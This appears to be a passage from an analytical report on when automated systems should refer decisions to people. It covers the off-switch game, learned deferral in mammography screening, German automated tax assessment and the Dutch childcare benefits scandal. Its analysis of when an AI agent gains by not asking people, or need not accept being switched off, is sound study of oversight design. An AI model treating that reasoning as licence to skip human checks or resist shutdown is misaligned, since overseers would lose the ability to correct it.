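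Friday asked its user in more states at first, and then in fewer, as the researchers increased the weight given to colleagues' waiting time. When the weight is low, Friday's mistakes about when the user will arrive do little harm, so it can decide alone. When the weight is very high, Friday can't risk a slow reply. Under a sensitivity threshold, by contrast, an agent never becomes less likely to refer a decision as the decision's sensitivity score rises. An agent that maximises expected value may make some very serious decisions itself because they are too urgent to refer.

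### What an answer is worth

Even an immediate reply is useless if the person would only tell the agent to do what it was going to do anyway. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which studies when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off, gives a way to calculate the value of asking. In the game, the robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or stop it. The person knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Switching off has a value of 0.

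Without asking, the robot can get the expected value of the action or 0, whichever is higher. If it asks, the person allows the action only when U is positive. The difference is

value of asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action's utility, U, is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the assistant asks first, the person prevents the bad outcome and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, a gain of 2.

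If the robot knows U for certain, the two terms are equal and asking is worth nothing, however high the stakes. Asking is also worth nothing if U is either 10 or 1,000, because the person will allow the action in both cases. Asking has value only when the answer might change what the agent does. That value grows in proportion to the stakes, so if both outcomes in the earlier example were a hundred times larger, asking would be worth 200.

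A high sensitivity score therefore does not show that asking a person will improve the decision. In the firefighting simulation, a rescue decision could score 5.22 even if the agent and every fire officer would have made the same choice. Conversely, Friday might be unable to predict what its user wants for lunch, and asking would help even though little is at stake. A designer who wants referrals to improve decisions also needs to estimate how often the person would disagree with the agent and be right.

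### When the person errs

The formula assumes a person who always makes the right choice. Suppose instead that the person makes the wrong one with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. In the same example, the value of asking becomes

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 20 − 7 = 2 − 11ε

Asking makes the expected outcome worse if the person errs more than about 18 per cent of the time. Most of the loss comes from the person stopping good actions, because most proposed actions are good.

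If the agent already knows the right answer, any chance of human error makes asking harmful. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot will defer to people of limited rationality only if it is uncertain about what they want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty lowers the value an agent can provide, and that the loss is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

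In one model of human error, people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. This assumption favours referring serious decisions to people, but it may be too optimistic about someone who is tired or frightened. In Electric Elves, Friday's planner used an even more optimistic assumption, that any reply from its user was correct. If some replies had been wrong, the planner would have overestimated H and waited too long for users to answer.

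### Decisions a person is owed

Some decisions may belong to a person even if asking does not improve them. Tambe could still have complained that nobody asked him, even if Friday had correctly predicted that he would agree to give the presentation. The wish for a human to be accountable for a rescue decision is similar, and is part of the case for meaningful human control. The formula can't determine which decisions belong to a person, because U measures the value of an action regardless of who chose it.

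A designer could add a value R for having a person be responsible for the decision, so that asking in the example is worth 2 − 11ε + R. If the person errs 30 per cent of the time, asking makes the outcome 1.3 worse on average than letting the agent act alone, so it is justified only if R is at least 1.3. Few people would want to put a number on responsibility, but a designer who refers such decisions to a person anyway is accepting the loss without stating it.

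Another possibility is a constraint like those Friday's users could write, which overrides any expected value. Such a constraint seems right for volunteering someone to give a talk, since waiting for an answer does little harm. It is harder to defend in a burning building, where a victim may die while the agent waits for a reply. R is better there, because enough harm from delay can outweigh it.

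Being asked also doesn't by itself make someone responsible in any useful sense. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) argue that meaningful human control depends on who decides, when they decide, and how much time they have for informed judgment. A supervisor may be entitled to make a decision, but could hardly be blamed for getting it wrong if it was referred to them thirty seconds before a roof collapsed.

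### Too little time to decide

In the worked example of the meeting, delay is bad for the team but does not affect how well the user decides. Neerincx and colleagues, who reviewed research on time pressure and held two workshops with experts, give reasons to expect that being rushed would affect the user's decision. People in a hurry rely more on rules of thumb, notice mainly the most obvious cues and settle for less evidence. Just expecting to be short of time can cause stress, which can make people stick to their first choice. Experts often have rules of thumb that work well under pressure, so the effect depends on who receives the referral. The review does not provide an error rate that a designer could put into the formula.

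A deadline does not always create pressure. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes measures that compare the time available with the time required. By such a measure, five minutes is plenty of time to say whether one will be late for a meeting, but could be far too little to assess an unfamiliar patient.

Extra time does not always help most, either. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of how well agents work together in separate roles, included a small study of people working alone, with two agents, or in teams of three. Time pressure was the most frequently chosen cause of failure (17 of 32 endorsements), followed by information missing between roles (14). Yet 12 participants who had worked alone thought that more time would have helped them less than a teammate in any of the roles. These are people's impressions, not measured effects, but they suggest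 that an agent referring a decision to a person should provide the relevant information and enough time to use it.

Time pressure could greatly reduce the value of asking. In the off-switch example, asking is worth 0.9 if the person errs 10 per cent of the time, but −0.2 if time pressure doubles the error rate to 20 per cent, even before subtracting any loss from waiting. The order of a planned sequence therefore matters, because an agent that asks first and decides later gives the person all the available time, whereas one that tries alone before asking gives the person only what is left. Postponing a deadline may also be worth more than the meeting example suggests, because it gives the user time to think as well as to reply. Neerincx and colleagues recommend planning in advance when people will be able to intervene, particularly in ethically sensitive decisions.

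Electric Elves planned each decision separately, even though a person who gets several questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Scerri and colleagues acknowledged this and left it for future work. The problem grows when a few people supervise many machines. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied planned handovers to a team of many drones and a few people, in which a software agent moves around the group and either gets a person's input or makes the decision itself. Before referring a decision to someone, an agent in such a team should also weigh the delay this causes to every other decision waiting for the same person.

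## Breast cancer screening sorted by risk score

In breast cancer screening, a sorting rule determines how many radiologists read each examination's mammograms, the X-ray images of the breast. European programmes normally use two radiologists, who read independently, although more than 99 per cent of examinations lead to no cancer diagnosis. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so a programme could gain a lot by using a second reader only where a second opinion is likely to matter.

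The software in these programmes predicts the risk that an image shows cancer, not the moral sensitivity of the case. Missing a cancer is a grave mistake for almost any woman, so cases differ much more in how likely cancer is than in how serious a wrong "all clear" would be.

### The MASAI trial

The main evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the image archive randomly assigned 105,934 women's examinations between April 2021 and December 2022. Half received standard double reading, and Transpara, a commercial program, gave each examination in the other half a risk score from 1 to 10.

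| Score | Risk group | Radiologists who read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Low | One |
| 8 or 9 | Intermediate | One, with suspicious areas marked |
| 10 | High | Two, with suspicious areas marked |
| 10, highest 1 per cent | Extra high | Two, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

The manufacturer calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of all examinations would receive each one, though in practice only 7.2 per cent scored 10. The trial's protocol required double reading for examinations that scored 10, and the radiologists could not change this threshold. They saw the score from the start but switched on the marks only after reading the images without them. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests, and a single reader who was unsure could send the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

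A person therefore still read every image, and the software never cleared a woman on its own. MASAI tested the effect of using one reader instead of two for most examinations.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
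| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44.2 per cent fewer readings. The sorting probably doesn't explain the extra cancers, because removing second readers should, if anything, lower the number found. The trial also gave radiologists scores and marks, which are a more likely cause. No group in the trial had only the sorting or only the marks, so the results can't separate the two effects.

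Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would have done harm. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with fewer interval cancers and also with slightly more. AI support narrowly met the trial's criterion, because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent.

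Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent with AI support, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit, even though it looks more decisive than the change in interval cancers. Sensitivity counts every cancer found as a success, including some that would presumably have turned up at the next screening and others that might never have harmed anyone. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference of 11, whereas screening found 76 more cancers. If most of those 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would probably have fallen much further. Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that AI support did not increase the detection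 of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

The Swedish results also come from a single trial of one program. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports that such programs used alone have an average accuracy of 0.89, meaning the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case. The review's prediction interval for a new screening programme runs from 0.73 to 0.96, so a hospital can't assume that it would get the Swedish results. Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting 700,000 women for a much larger test, according to Redacción Médica's *La IA afronta su mayor prueba mundial para detectar cáncer de mama* (2026).

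### Images that no radiologist reads

A study in Córdoba, Spain, included an AI strategy in which examinations that Transpara scored 7 or lower counted as normal without any radiologist reading them. Radiologists therefore could not take back a low-scored case. Two radiologists read the remaining examinations with the software's support. The researchers set the cut-off.

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, the study, known as AITIC, put all 31,301 women in a single group whose examinations went through double reading both with and without the software. Radiologists doing the ordinary reading therefore looked at the low-risk images too, and no woman depended on the software alone. This was a sensible precaution, and it let the researchers compare both strategies on the same women.

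Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent. In a group of this size, that means about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls, or seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about one in MASAI. The gain in detection came from ordinary mammograms, and detection stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

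The net gain of 31 cancers is the number that only the AI strategy found minus the number that only the ordinary readers found. Any cancer that the ordinary readers found in a low-scored image would be a missed decision under the AI strategy. The strategy can miss several such cancers and still produce a net gain if the supported readers find more additional cancers in the remaining images. The screening programme may therefore benefit overall even though women whose cancers were in unread images are worse off.

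Norwegian data give an idea of how many cancers such a cut-off would miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that 1.8 per cent of the cancers detected at screening were among the 70 per cent of examinations with the lowest scores. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a smaller Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, in which cutting human reading by about 70 per cent would have missed 2.7 per cent of cancers.

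Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and double reading finds 600 cancers. Leaving the 70 per cent of examinations with the lowest risk scores unread would save 140,000 readings. At a miss rate of 1.8 per cent, the programme would miss about 11 of the 600 cancers, or one for every 13,000 readings saved. At 2.7 per cent, it would miss about 16. Both studies used old examinations, so they measure what the software would have missed but not what radiologists might have found with the time saved.

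*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which reports the GEMINI study, modelled several ways of letting software replace the second reader for some examinations. One cut-off would have saved 44 per cent of the work and missed one cancer that routine double reading found. A slightly more cautious cut-off would have saved 37 per cent and missed none. One cancer is too few to show that the first cut-off is worse. Tuning these thresholds is generally difficult because misses are so rare that even a study of thousands of women may contain hardly any.

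A software update can also change which women a fixed cut-off sends to double reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program on the same kind of Norwegian data. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers detected at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5 per cent. This update was an improvement, but someone has to check the effect of each new version.

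This checking matters more when no radiologist sees the low-scored images. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the Spanish researchers, who call for automated control of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software's performance before any programme adopts their strategy. They also say that the ethical implications need careful consideration. If a cancer turns up later in an image that no radiologist read, responsibility has to rest with whoever approved the cut-off and its expected misses.

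### When a referral is worth its cost

A simple cost rule shows why sorting by risk can work in screening, and what sorting by stakes alone leaves out. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision, a the machine's probability of error, h the person's probability of error, and c the cost of a referral, such as the person's time. If the machine decides, the expected loss is aL. If the person decides, it is hL + c. The machine should therefore refer the decision when

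aL > hL + c, or L(a − h) > c.

With a = 0.05, h = 0.03 and c = 1, the person is right two percentage points more often than the machine, and the threshold is L = 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. A decision with a loss of 60 goes to the person because the referral prevents a loss of 1.2 on average, which is more than its burden of 1. A decision with a loss of 40 stays with the machine because a referral would prevent a loss of only 0.8.

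This is a threshold on stakes as long as a − h is the same for every case. In the table, c stays at 1 and the accuracy gap varies. All the figures are invented.

| Case | L | a − h | L(a − h) | Threshold of 50 on stakes | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave, but easy for both | 200 | 0.002 | 0.4 | Refer | Keep |
| Typical | 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | Refer | Refer |
| Minor, but confusing for the machine | 20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | Keep | Refer |
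| Grave, and the person errs more | 200 | −0.01 | −2.0 | Refer | Keep |

The threshold on stakes gets three of the four cases wrong. It could still work if the gap grew with the stakes in the right way, but a designer would have to measure the gap to know that, and could then use the cost rule directly. The firefighting agents had no estimate of that gap. Like the value of asking, the cost rule leaves out any benefit of having a person accountable for the decision.

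In double reading, the choice is between one radiologist and two, so a becomes the error rate of one and h that of two. A second radiologist can catch a cancer only if one is present, so the gap between a and h depends heavily on the risk of cancer. MASAI used the older of the two program versions in the Norwegian comparison. If 87.1 per cent of the cancers found in the trial also scored 10, about one in 13 examinations with that score led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 1,100 of the others.

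Suppose, again with invented rates, that the first reader misses a fifth of cancers and the second catches half of those. A second reading then catches nearly eight more cancers per 1,000 examinations that score 10, and one more per 11,000 other examinations. If avoiding a missed cancer is worth the cost of 1,000 readings, the second reading is worth 7.7 times its cost in the first group and 0.09 times its cost in the second. A risk score is therefore quite a good proxy for the accuracy gap in screening.

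The risk score is a poor guide when the software underrates a cancer. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found more of most types of cancer than standard reading did, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be subtle on a mammogram. The difference may well be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that the software gives these cancers low scores. If it did, though, only one person would read those mammograms when a second reader might help.

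### Learning when to defer

Methods for estimating the gap grew out of research on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied a machine that may reject a character instead of guessing. His rule rejects a character when the probability of the best guess is below 1 − t, for some fixed t. Chow showed that if the machine's probabilities are correct, no other rule gives fewer errors for the same share of rejections.

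The cost rule turns into Chow's rule when the person's error rate and the loss are the same for all cases. The machine should then refer any case where its own chance of error exceeds

t = h + c/L.

With h = 0.03, c = 1 and L = 50, t is 0.05. The machine needs only an estimate of its own uncertainty. A breast screening system from the German company Vara worked in a similar way, referring an examination to a radiologist whenever it was not certain enough, according to Health Imaging. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that, on past examinations, the system and a radiologist together detected 89.8 per cent of cancers, compared with 87.2 per cent for an average unaided radiologist and 84.6 per cent for the software alone. The combination also had the highest specificity of the three.

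But a case that is difficult for the software may also be difficult for the radiologist, and referring it then takes time and gains little. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) therefore trained a model on both the correct answers and the decisions of the person who would receive the referrals. With this method, which they called learning to defer, the model could learn to keep a difficult case if the person was likely to do no better, and to pass on an apparently easy one if the person had information that the model lacked.

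Training such a model is awkward because the number of wrong decisions by the whole team changes in jumps as the model changes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smoother quantity to minimise instead. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best rule. If referral has no cost, that rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right about the case. If referral has a cost, the person's probability of being right must exceed the model's by more than c/L, which is the cost rule with a and h estimated for each case.

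The method needs a record of what people decided and what the right answer was. Screening programmes, unlike most fire brigades and emergency units, have one because they keep each radiologist's reading and can later find out from biopsies and cancer registries who had cancer.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that adds a second model to an existing diagnostic program. For each case, the second model chooses between the program's result and deferring to a clinician, without seeing the image. It learns from the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true result in past cases to identify the score ranges where the program has been more reliable than the clinician. It defers in the other ranges. On data from a British screening programme,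 CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than double reading and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 per cent, with the same rate of missed cancers.

CoDoC is simple, so it is easy to add to a commercial program whose inner workings the hospital can't see. But its simplicity limits what it can learn, because it handles two women with the same score the same way even if one image contains something only a radiologist would recognise. The test was also retrospective, using readings that radiologists had made in their normal work before CoDoC sorted the images.

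More recent theory covers several experts. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil et al., 2025) describes a system that chooses how many experts to consult about each case, based on how good they are and what they cost. MASAI used a fixed score to make a very similar choice, between one reader and two. MASAI and AITIC provided results from live screening, which the theory lacked, but neither used a model of when the radiologists were likely to be right. They show that a well-chosen cut-off on risk can perform well, but whether learned deferral would do better is still an open question.

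### What sorting does to the reader

All these methods estimate a person's error rate from past work, but sorting examinations by risk score changes the work they do next. If nobody reads the lowest-scored 63.6 per cent of examinations, as in the AI strategy in Córdoba, cancer becomes almost three times as common among the rest. MASAI's radiologists still read every examination, but they knew the scores, so in effect they read one group in which cancer was fairly common and another in which it was extremely rare.

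People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer to a hospital's normal workload, and radiologists missed 30 per cent of them. Six radiologists later read the same images in a test where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. This suggests that sorting mammograms by risk would make radiologists better at spotting cancer in the high-risk group and worse at spotting it in the low-risk group.

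Hernström and colleagues showed the scores so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms where cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers where it was likely. El País' *El cribado con ayuda de la IA mejora la detección temprana* (2026) reports that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, thinks the scores probably did influence the radiologists. This bias is helpful on average, but a cancer with a low score has two disadvantages, because only one radiologist looks for it and that radiologist has been given a reason not to expect it.

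However, the readers did not simply follow the software. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the 655 examinations in the extra-high group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. This is fairly strong evidence against automation bias for high scores. It is weaker evidence against such bias for low scores, where accepting the software's assessment takes no effort and mistakes come to light much later, if at all.

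Radiologists may also have changed as they got used to the system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The final totals imply about 7 per 1,000 with AI support and 4.5 without among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and perhaps came to trust it more. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the increase, but if trust did grow, a 20-month trial would show only the beginning of its effect.

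Loss of skill is harder to study. A radiologist who now reads 5,000 examinations a year would read about 2,800 if MASAI's arrangement cut everyone's work equally. If a programme also stopped showing its radiologists the low-risk images, they would see less of the normal variation among healthy breasts, but they would see more cancers per hour, which might sharpen their judgement. We can't tell from MASAI whether radiologists would lose skill, because the same 16 read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which. Any loss of skill would have affected both groups.

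The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

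A drop of a fifth within three months is alarming if the software caused it. But the study was observational, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those done with the software), so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Also, the software helped doctors during examinations and did not decide which patients they would examine. A doctor who has relied on highlighted growths may search less carefully without them, whereas a radiologist who reads only high-risk images still searches every day, though in an unusual mix of cases. The Polish result is a reason to measure radiologists' skill in sorted screening, but we can't use it to predict what we would find.

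If sorting did erode skill, the cost rule would make the problem worse. Suppose lack of practice raises the person's error rate in the earlier example from 0.03 to 0.04. The gap halves, and the threshold rises from L = 50 to L = 100. The machine then keeps more decisions, and the person gets even less practice. At an error rate of 0.05, the rule stops referring decisions altogether. Each update would be correct on the latest figures, but a programme that wanted to keep its readers competent would have to give them some cases that the rule would leave to the machine.

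## Which tax returns and benefit claims an official sees

In the Swedish and Spanish screening studies, a radiologist looked at every woman's images, but German tax officials don't look at every tax return. Since January 2017 the law has allowed tax offices to issue assessments that no official has seen. A program sorts the returns by the risk that the state will lose tax, not by how much the decision matters to the taxpayer. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* describes this risk system as a way to uphold the principle of investigation, the duty of German authorities to establish the facts of a case themselves.

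### Assessment without an official

Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, Germany's general tax law, lets an authority assess a tax by automated means alone, using the taxpayer's statements and the information it already holds, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can supply such a reason by filling in a field on the return with anything they want an official to consider, such as a legal view that differs from the tax office's.

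*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the audit court of Rhineland-Palatinate, explains that the filter searches each return for signs of lost tax, such as an item the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure that differs sharply from last year's. If the filter finds none, the assessment can go out electronically. Otherwise, it issues notes on what to check, and the official is generally expected to deal only with those.

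According to the latest government figure, 16.7 per cent of income tax assessments in 2024 were made without an official. The share was 12.9 per cent in 2022 and 14.3 per cent in 2023, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). The Bund der Steuerzahler (2024), a taxpayers' association, puts it higher, at 20.5 per cent for 2023 and just under 22 per cent for 2024. The two may be counting different sets of returns. Officials still handle most returns by either count, but these percentages understate the filter's influence, because an official who follows the notes on a flagged return may never look at the rest of it.

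Section 88(5) sets four minimum duties for any such risk system. In the translation in the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany*, the system must ensure that

- it selects enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively;
- officials review the cases that it sorts out as needing review;
- officials can select cases for comprehensive review themselves;
- regular reviews determine whether the system is meeting its objectives.

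Officials' right to select cases lets them reallocate a return from the machine to themselves. It has the same weakness as the override in the triage experiments, because an official has little reason to pick out a return that nobody has looked at. Officials can't change the criteria. The highest tax authorities of the German states set the details in consultation with the Federal Ministry of Finance, so that taxpayers are treated the same across the country, and they should take administrative costs into account. Staff shortages give these authorities a motive to keep referrals down. In 2024 the tax offices had the equivalent of about 96,900 full-time staff and nearly 6,900 unfilled posts.

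The authorities must keep the details secret if publishing them could jeopardise the consistency and lawfulness of taxation. For example, if people knew that the filter ignored work expenses below 1,000 euros (an invented limit), some would claim 990. But secrecy also keeps taxpayers from finding out whether the filter singles them out unfairly. In a statement to the Bundestag, the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, argued that the system should find more faulty returns than random selection would, without bias towards particular groups, and that people should be able to trace and contest its results. The basic technology is also unclear to outsiders. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* describes it as machine learning, while the audit court calls it a programmed filter with risk rules.

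### What random checks reveal

Suppose a million returns arrive and the filter flags 100,000 of them. Officials check the flagged returns and find errors in 30,000. This result doesn't show how many errors the filter missed, because it would be the same even if the 900,000 returns that officials didn't open were full of mistakes.

Suppose that officials also check 9,000 of the unflagged returns at random and find that 90 are wrong. The error rate in the sample is 1 per cent, so the 900,000 unflagged returns should contain about 9,000 errors, of which officials have seen and corrected only 90. The sample lets them estimate that the filter caught about 30,000 of 39,000 errors, or 77 per cent, which they could not do without it. If the sample had contained 900 errors instead of 90, the estimate would be 90,000 errors among the unflagged returns, and the filter would have caught only 25 per cent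 of all errors.

The sample has to be reasonably large because errors below the threshold are rare. With 90 errors in 9,000 returns, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from about 7,200 to 10,800. With 5 errors in 500 returns, the estimated rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 3,000 to 21,000, which is too wide to show whether last year's change to the filter helped.

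In practice the German states select 2 per cent of cases at random. Rhineland-Palatinate selected 3 per cent before the 2018 tax year. Two per cent is plenty for a state with more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, provided officials examine the selected returns thoroughly.

Auditors from the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz went through 488 randomly selected assessments and found defects in how officials had processed 293 of them, or 60 per cent. They also counted cases where an official had failed to look into the facts properly, so the figure is not the share of taxpayers who paid the wrong amount. Officials had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five, and sometimes did not check a doubtful commuting distance. The auditors could see no difference in depth between these reviews and ordinary ones, where an official only works through the filter's notes.

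Weak checks make the estimate of unseen errors too low. If officials in the example notice only half of the wrong returns in their sample, the true number of errors below the threshold is about 18,000, twice the estimate. The filter then looks safer than it is, which could seem to justify letting it handle more returns without an official. The federal and state working groups that adjust the risk rules rely largely on results from the random cases, so the auditors concluded that the groups had no assured basis for nationwide decisions.

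Officials did not look harder partly because the national rules called for a deeper review but did not specify what one involves. It also seems likely that people relax when a return carries no warning, much as a low risk score might make a radiologist less alert. The state tax office replied that officials had processed most of these cases before it trained them, and that they were now changing more assessments. It rejected the proposal that a section head should countersign random cases, saying this did not fit a national scheme then in preparation. The audit courts of Bavaria and Berlin had made similar findings, and in 2022 the Bavarian parliament asked its government to fix defects in the risk system, according to a follow-up document from Bavaria's audit court, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof.

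Faulty data can also weaken the filter. In nearly 40 per cent of the cases the Rhineland-Palatinate auditors examined, the tax office had not recorded the taxpayer's statements correctly. Officials had sometimes entered the same item under different codes in successive years, and a filter that looks for sudden changes can't work on such figures.

Random checks could in principle also protect taxpayers. Section 88(1) obliges officials to consider circumstances in the taxpayer's favour too, but a filter for lost tax is not designed to flag somebody who forgot to claim an allowance. That mistake poses no risk to the treasury, but it may matter a great deal to a person on a low income. An official who reviews the whole return in a random check might notice it.

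### Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013 the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration used a risk model that learned from past cases to predict how likely a claim for childcare benefit was to be incorrect. The highest-scoring claims went to an official. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the official had to review the claim by hand without any information about why the score was high. In Germany, by contrast, a flag comes with a note on what to check.

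| | German income tax | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What the system predicted | Risk of lost tax | Risk that the claim was incorrect |
| Who set the criteria for referral | State tax authorities, with the federal ministry | The tax administration |
| What the official could see | The return, with notes on what to check | The claim, without the reasons for its score |
| What the official could change | The assessment, and which returns to review | The decision on the claim |

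An official in that position has to search for a fault without knowing where it might be, and cannot tell if the system flagged the claim for a bad reason, as it sometimes did. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the benefits office had used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the risk model, had also used it to look for organised fraud, and had kept unneeded records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which still covered about 1.4 million people in May 2018. The authority judged the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros. An official who could see that nationality had raised a score might have objected years earlier.

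In the Dutch system, the harm a needless referral did to parents far outweighed the official's wasted time, even though review by a person is supposed to be a safeguard. According to Amnesty, parents the system selected had their benefits suspended and faced hostile investigations. As officials and courts then read the law, a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

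The risk model caused only part of the scandal. Many parents came under suspicion because of fraud investigations into childminding agencies, and the harsh repayments resulted from how the law was interpreted. A perfectly fair model would have left both problems in place. It's also hard to say how many families would have escaped without the model.

Checking only high-scoring claims can also make a model's bias look justified. Suppose two groups each file 10,000 claims, and 2 per cent of each group's claims are wrong. If officials check 1,000 claims from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about 20 errors in the first and 2 in the second. A model that treated every unchecked claim as correct would estimate an error rate ten times as high for the first group and keep selecting more of its claims. Amnesty warned of this kind of discriminatory loop in self-learning systems.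 A random sample from both groups would show that the error rates are equal.

### Who answers for the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them, as a tax assessment does, or affects them to a similar degree. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, decisions made with explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The German rule relies on the last exception.

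The main safeguard is the taxpayer's right to object after the assessment. The taxpayer has one month to do so, and the tax office must then re-examine the whole case. When the office issues assessments automatically, section 91 of the Fiscal Code allows it to skip the hearing it would normally offer beforehand. Objections work for taxpayers who notice that they have paid too much, but nobody objects to paying too little, so objections can't replace random checks.

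The tax office is legally responsible for an assessment even when the machine does not pass it to an official. Under Section 155(4), the office's decision counts as complete when the processing ends. This leaves no gap in legal responsibility, but the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires someone who understands the system as well as someone who is responsible for it. The people who know the risk rules best are in the working groups, while a taxpayer's objection goes to the local office.

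Article 22 is harder to apply when a person receives a score before making the decision. In a case before the EU Court of Justice, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The Court reasoned that the customer would otherwise have nobody to ask about the score, because the agency could say that it only prepares decisions and the bank couldn't explain the score.

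The Court's reasoning fits the Dutch case fairly well. An official who knows only that a score is high depends heavily on it, even if the official nominally makes the final decision. It is less clear whether a score counts as a decision when it only determines who gets a review. The German flag mostly triggers a closer look at a few items, which hardly amounts to a legal effect. The argument that a flag counts as a decision is much stronger when it immediately stops a family's payments. The Court was dealing with loans and did not settle either situation.

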